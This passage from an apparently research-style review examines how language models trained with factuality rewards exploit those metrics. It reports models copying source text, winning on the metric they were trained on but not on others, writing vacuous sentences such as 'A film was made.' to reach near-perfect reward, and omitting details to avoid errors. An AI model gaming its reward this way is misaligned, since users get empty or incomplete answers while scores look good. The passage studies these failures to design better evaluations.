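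Newer models still learn to copy. After Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with plain GRPO to raise the share of supported sentences, 81.0% of its answers on ASQA contained no sentence the model had written itself, up from 15.4% before training.

### Learning the metric

If a model has learned the quirks of a metric, its score on that metric should rise much more than its scores on others. FactGen used FactCC to rank its training candidates. On XSum, its FactCC score rose by 14.88 points, while its SummaC score rose by 3.02 and its QuestEval score fell by 0.23. Wan and Bansal's XSum results show a similar pattern for DAE masking, which uses the DAE metric to decide which words to train on.

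| Model | DAE sentence error | FactCC | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | 60.70 | 23.99 | 24.67 |
| CLIFF | 53.14 | 23.77 | 29.33 |
| DAE masking | 35.52 | 25.43 | 31.99 |
| FactPEGASUS | 38.66 | 34.32 | 39.66 |

DAE masking had the lowest error on its own metric, DAE, but its FactCC score hardly improved. People rated FactPEGASUS higher than DAE masking, though the difference was not quite significant. FactCC isn't a neutral test either, since FactPEGASUS used it to choose pre-training sentences. People also rated DAE masking above BART-base, so its gain on DAE was probably not just an artifact of the metric.

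Unequal gains across metrics are only a warning sign, because metrics differ in scale and in the errors they detect. Even a lenient metric can measure an improvement accurately. In Roit and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiment on XSum, the lenient entailment model's acceptance rate rose by 31 points, and human raters' acceptance rate rose by 29.

Outputs that score well but are plainly bad give more direct evidence. Pham and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with the same support reward as Qwen, and it came to answer questions with sentences such as "A film was made." Its reward rose from 87.3 to 99.8 out of 100, while the share of expected short answers found in its output fell from 35.2% to 0.5%. Measuring copying would not have revealed the problem, because the share of copied words fell from 45.5% to 4.6%.

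A second checker, not used in training, also missed the failure. It rated 99.8% of the sentences the model wrote itself as supported, up from 83.0%. Both checkers test whether the passages support a sentence, and the passages usually do support "A film was made." Looking for the expected answers exposed the failure because it measures whether the text contains those answers rather than whether its sentences are supported.

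*Learning to Reason for Factuality* reports a similar failure in long answers written without a supplied source. The table shows how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the base model's under different rewards.

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Share of supported claims | 43.5% |
| … plus number of supported claims | 36.9% |
| … plus relevance | 54.4% |
| All three | 45.7% |

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, adding a reward for the number of supported claims raised both that number and the share of claims that were supported, but lowered the answers' win rate. According to the paper, the model had added general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. Rewarding relevance instead solved much of this problem and raised the share of supported claims by 23.1 points. However, the relevance reward comes from a language model that compares the answer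 with the base model's, which is close to what the win rate measures.

Amatya and colleagues compared the rewards of five factuality methods by scoring every method's outputs with every reward, adjusting for length. Only two rewards scored their own method's outputs highest, one of them because all the other outputs failed its format check. A third reward, from FLAME, scored the untrained model's outputs above FLAME's own. The short training runs may partly explain these results, but the rewards clearly don't measure one common quality.

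A sound test therefore needs a different kind of metric from the one used in training. A model trained on an entailment score, for example, could be tested with a question-based metric or a check for expected answers. The test also needs human raters who can see the source but don't know which system wrote each output. Lan and colleagues' raters knew which output was BART's. Pham and colleagues used blinded raters, who preferred the model trained with credit for single sentences in 22 of 75 pairs and the untrained model in 12. That difference could be due to chance, so 75 pairs are too few to confirm a small improvement.

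Even an independent metric can be misleading if the evidence it uses is incomplete. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points for the longer outputs, and the methods changed rank. In a sample of 300 claims, among those on which two human annotators agreed, the web-based metric was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Supplying a source avoids the problem of incomplete evidence, because everyone checks against the same text, but the metric can still misjudge claims.

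### Saying less

A model makes fewer errors if it makes fewer claims. In the extreme case it refuses to answer, but smaller omissions are harder to detect. Ye and colleagues trained summarizers on pairs where two faithfulness metrics agreed. They then asked GPT-4o-mini to compare summaries from before and after training, using 500 sources per dataset. The table shows the change in AlignScore and the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won.

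| Model | XSum: AlignScore | Wins | TL;DR: AlignScore | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | +24.7 | 51.4% | +9.3 | 47.2% |
| GPT-J | +16.1 | 44.2% | +4.2 | 46.8% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | +2.6 | 42.0% | +2.1 | 43.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 7B) | +0.7 | 39.0% | +1.8 | 40.8% |

With 500 comparisons, a win rate between about 46% and 54% is consistent with no preference. Both BART results and GPT-J's result on TL;DR fall in that range, but in the other five cases the judge clearly preferred the model's summaries from before training. For LLaMA on XSum, the trained model won 42.0% of the time.

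The judge's reasons were mostly about detail. Ye and colleagues explain that their models leave out details to reduce the risk of error, and they consider some of those details unnecessary. That view fits the judge's instructions, which were to look for the most important points and a summary that was "not overly specific". Either the missing details were important after all, or the judge favored detail despite its instructions. There are no human ratings to settle this. The judge also seems to give faithfulness little weight, because BART only tied on XSum despite its large gain there.

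Whether an omission is a fault depends on what the model left out. If a summary of the article about Arteta leaves out the unsupported job at Manchester City, the training has worked. Leaving out a minor detail that the source does support can also improve a summary, because summaries are meant to be short. But a summary of a hospital stay that omits a drug allergy recorded in the notes could be entirely faithful and still dangerous. These cases can't be distinguished by a score based only on the claims in the output.

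### Measuring completeness as well

To detect a harmful omission, an evaluation needs a list of what the output should contain. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) uses such lists in a reward for free-form answers. Each required point $j$ has a weight $w_j$, and a language model sets $s_j$ to 1 if the answer includes it and 0 if not. Recall is then

$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j s_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

A model can raise recall by writing a great deal, much of it useless. The method therefore also computes precision, $P$, the share of the answer's statements that are both necessary and correct, and uses a weighted harmonic mean of the two as the reward. With equal weights this is $2PR/(P+R)$. Here are three invented answers to a question with four equally important points:

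| Answer | Statements | Necessary and correct | Points included | Precision | Recall | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Moderate | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Padded | 12 | 4 | 4 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

For summaries, "correct" would have to mean "supported by the source". A combined score is convenient for training but less suitable for evaluation. An answer with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.6 scores 0.75, the same as one with a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 1, although the first omits information and the second may invent it. Reporting precision and recall separately lets readers decide which fault matters more to them.

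Human references are an obvious place to get the list of required points, but if a reference contains details that the source doesn't support, a faithful summary will appear incomplete. Checking each required point against the source first would prevent this.

Relevance filters are another partial remedy. When Amatya and colleagues no longer counted a claim as supported if it was irrelevant to the prompt, the share of supported claims fell by 4 to 7 percentage points for biographies and 11 to 15 for general questions. But people agreed with only 55% of the filter's removals, so the true drop is probably smaller.

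The table averages Pham and colleagues' results over four models and five datasets. "Reference content" is the percentage of the reference answer that the model's answer covers. The last two columns show how often each of two judges preferred the model's answer to the untrained model's, with a tie counting as half.

| Training | Supported sentences | Reference content | Wins (Gemma) | Wins (Mistral) |
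|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5 | 45.0 | – | – |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.7 | 42.0 | 43.6 | 43.4 |
| Penalty on copying | 90.2 | 31.4 | 34.8 | 30.8 |
| Reward for each supported sentence | 92.2 | 45.1 | 49.5 | 48.0 |
| Credit only for the model's own informative sentences | 90.6 | 46.8 | 51.0 | 49.1 |

GRPO with a KL penalty produced the highest share of supported sentences, but its answers covered less of the reference than the untrained model's, and both judges rated them lower. The penalty on copying raised support by almost seven points, but the answers lost nearly a third of the reference content. Rewarding each supported sentence avoided that loss, but the models copied more than before on every dataset. Only the last method raised both support and reference content without increasing copying, and the judges rated its answers about as good as the untrained model's.
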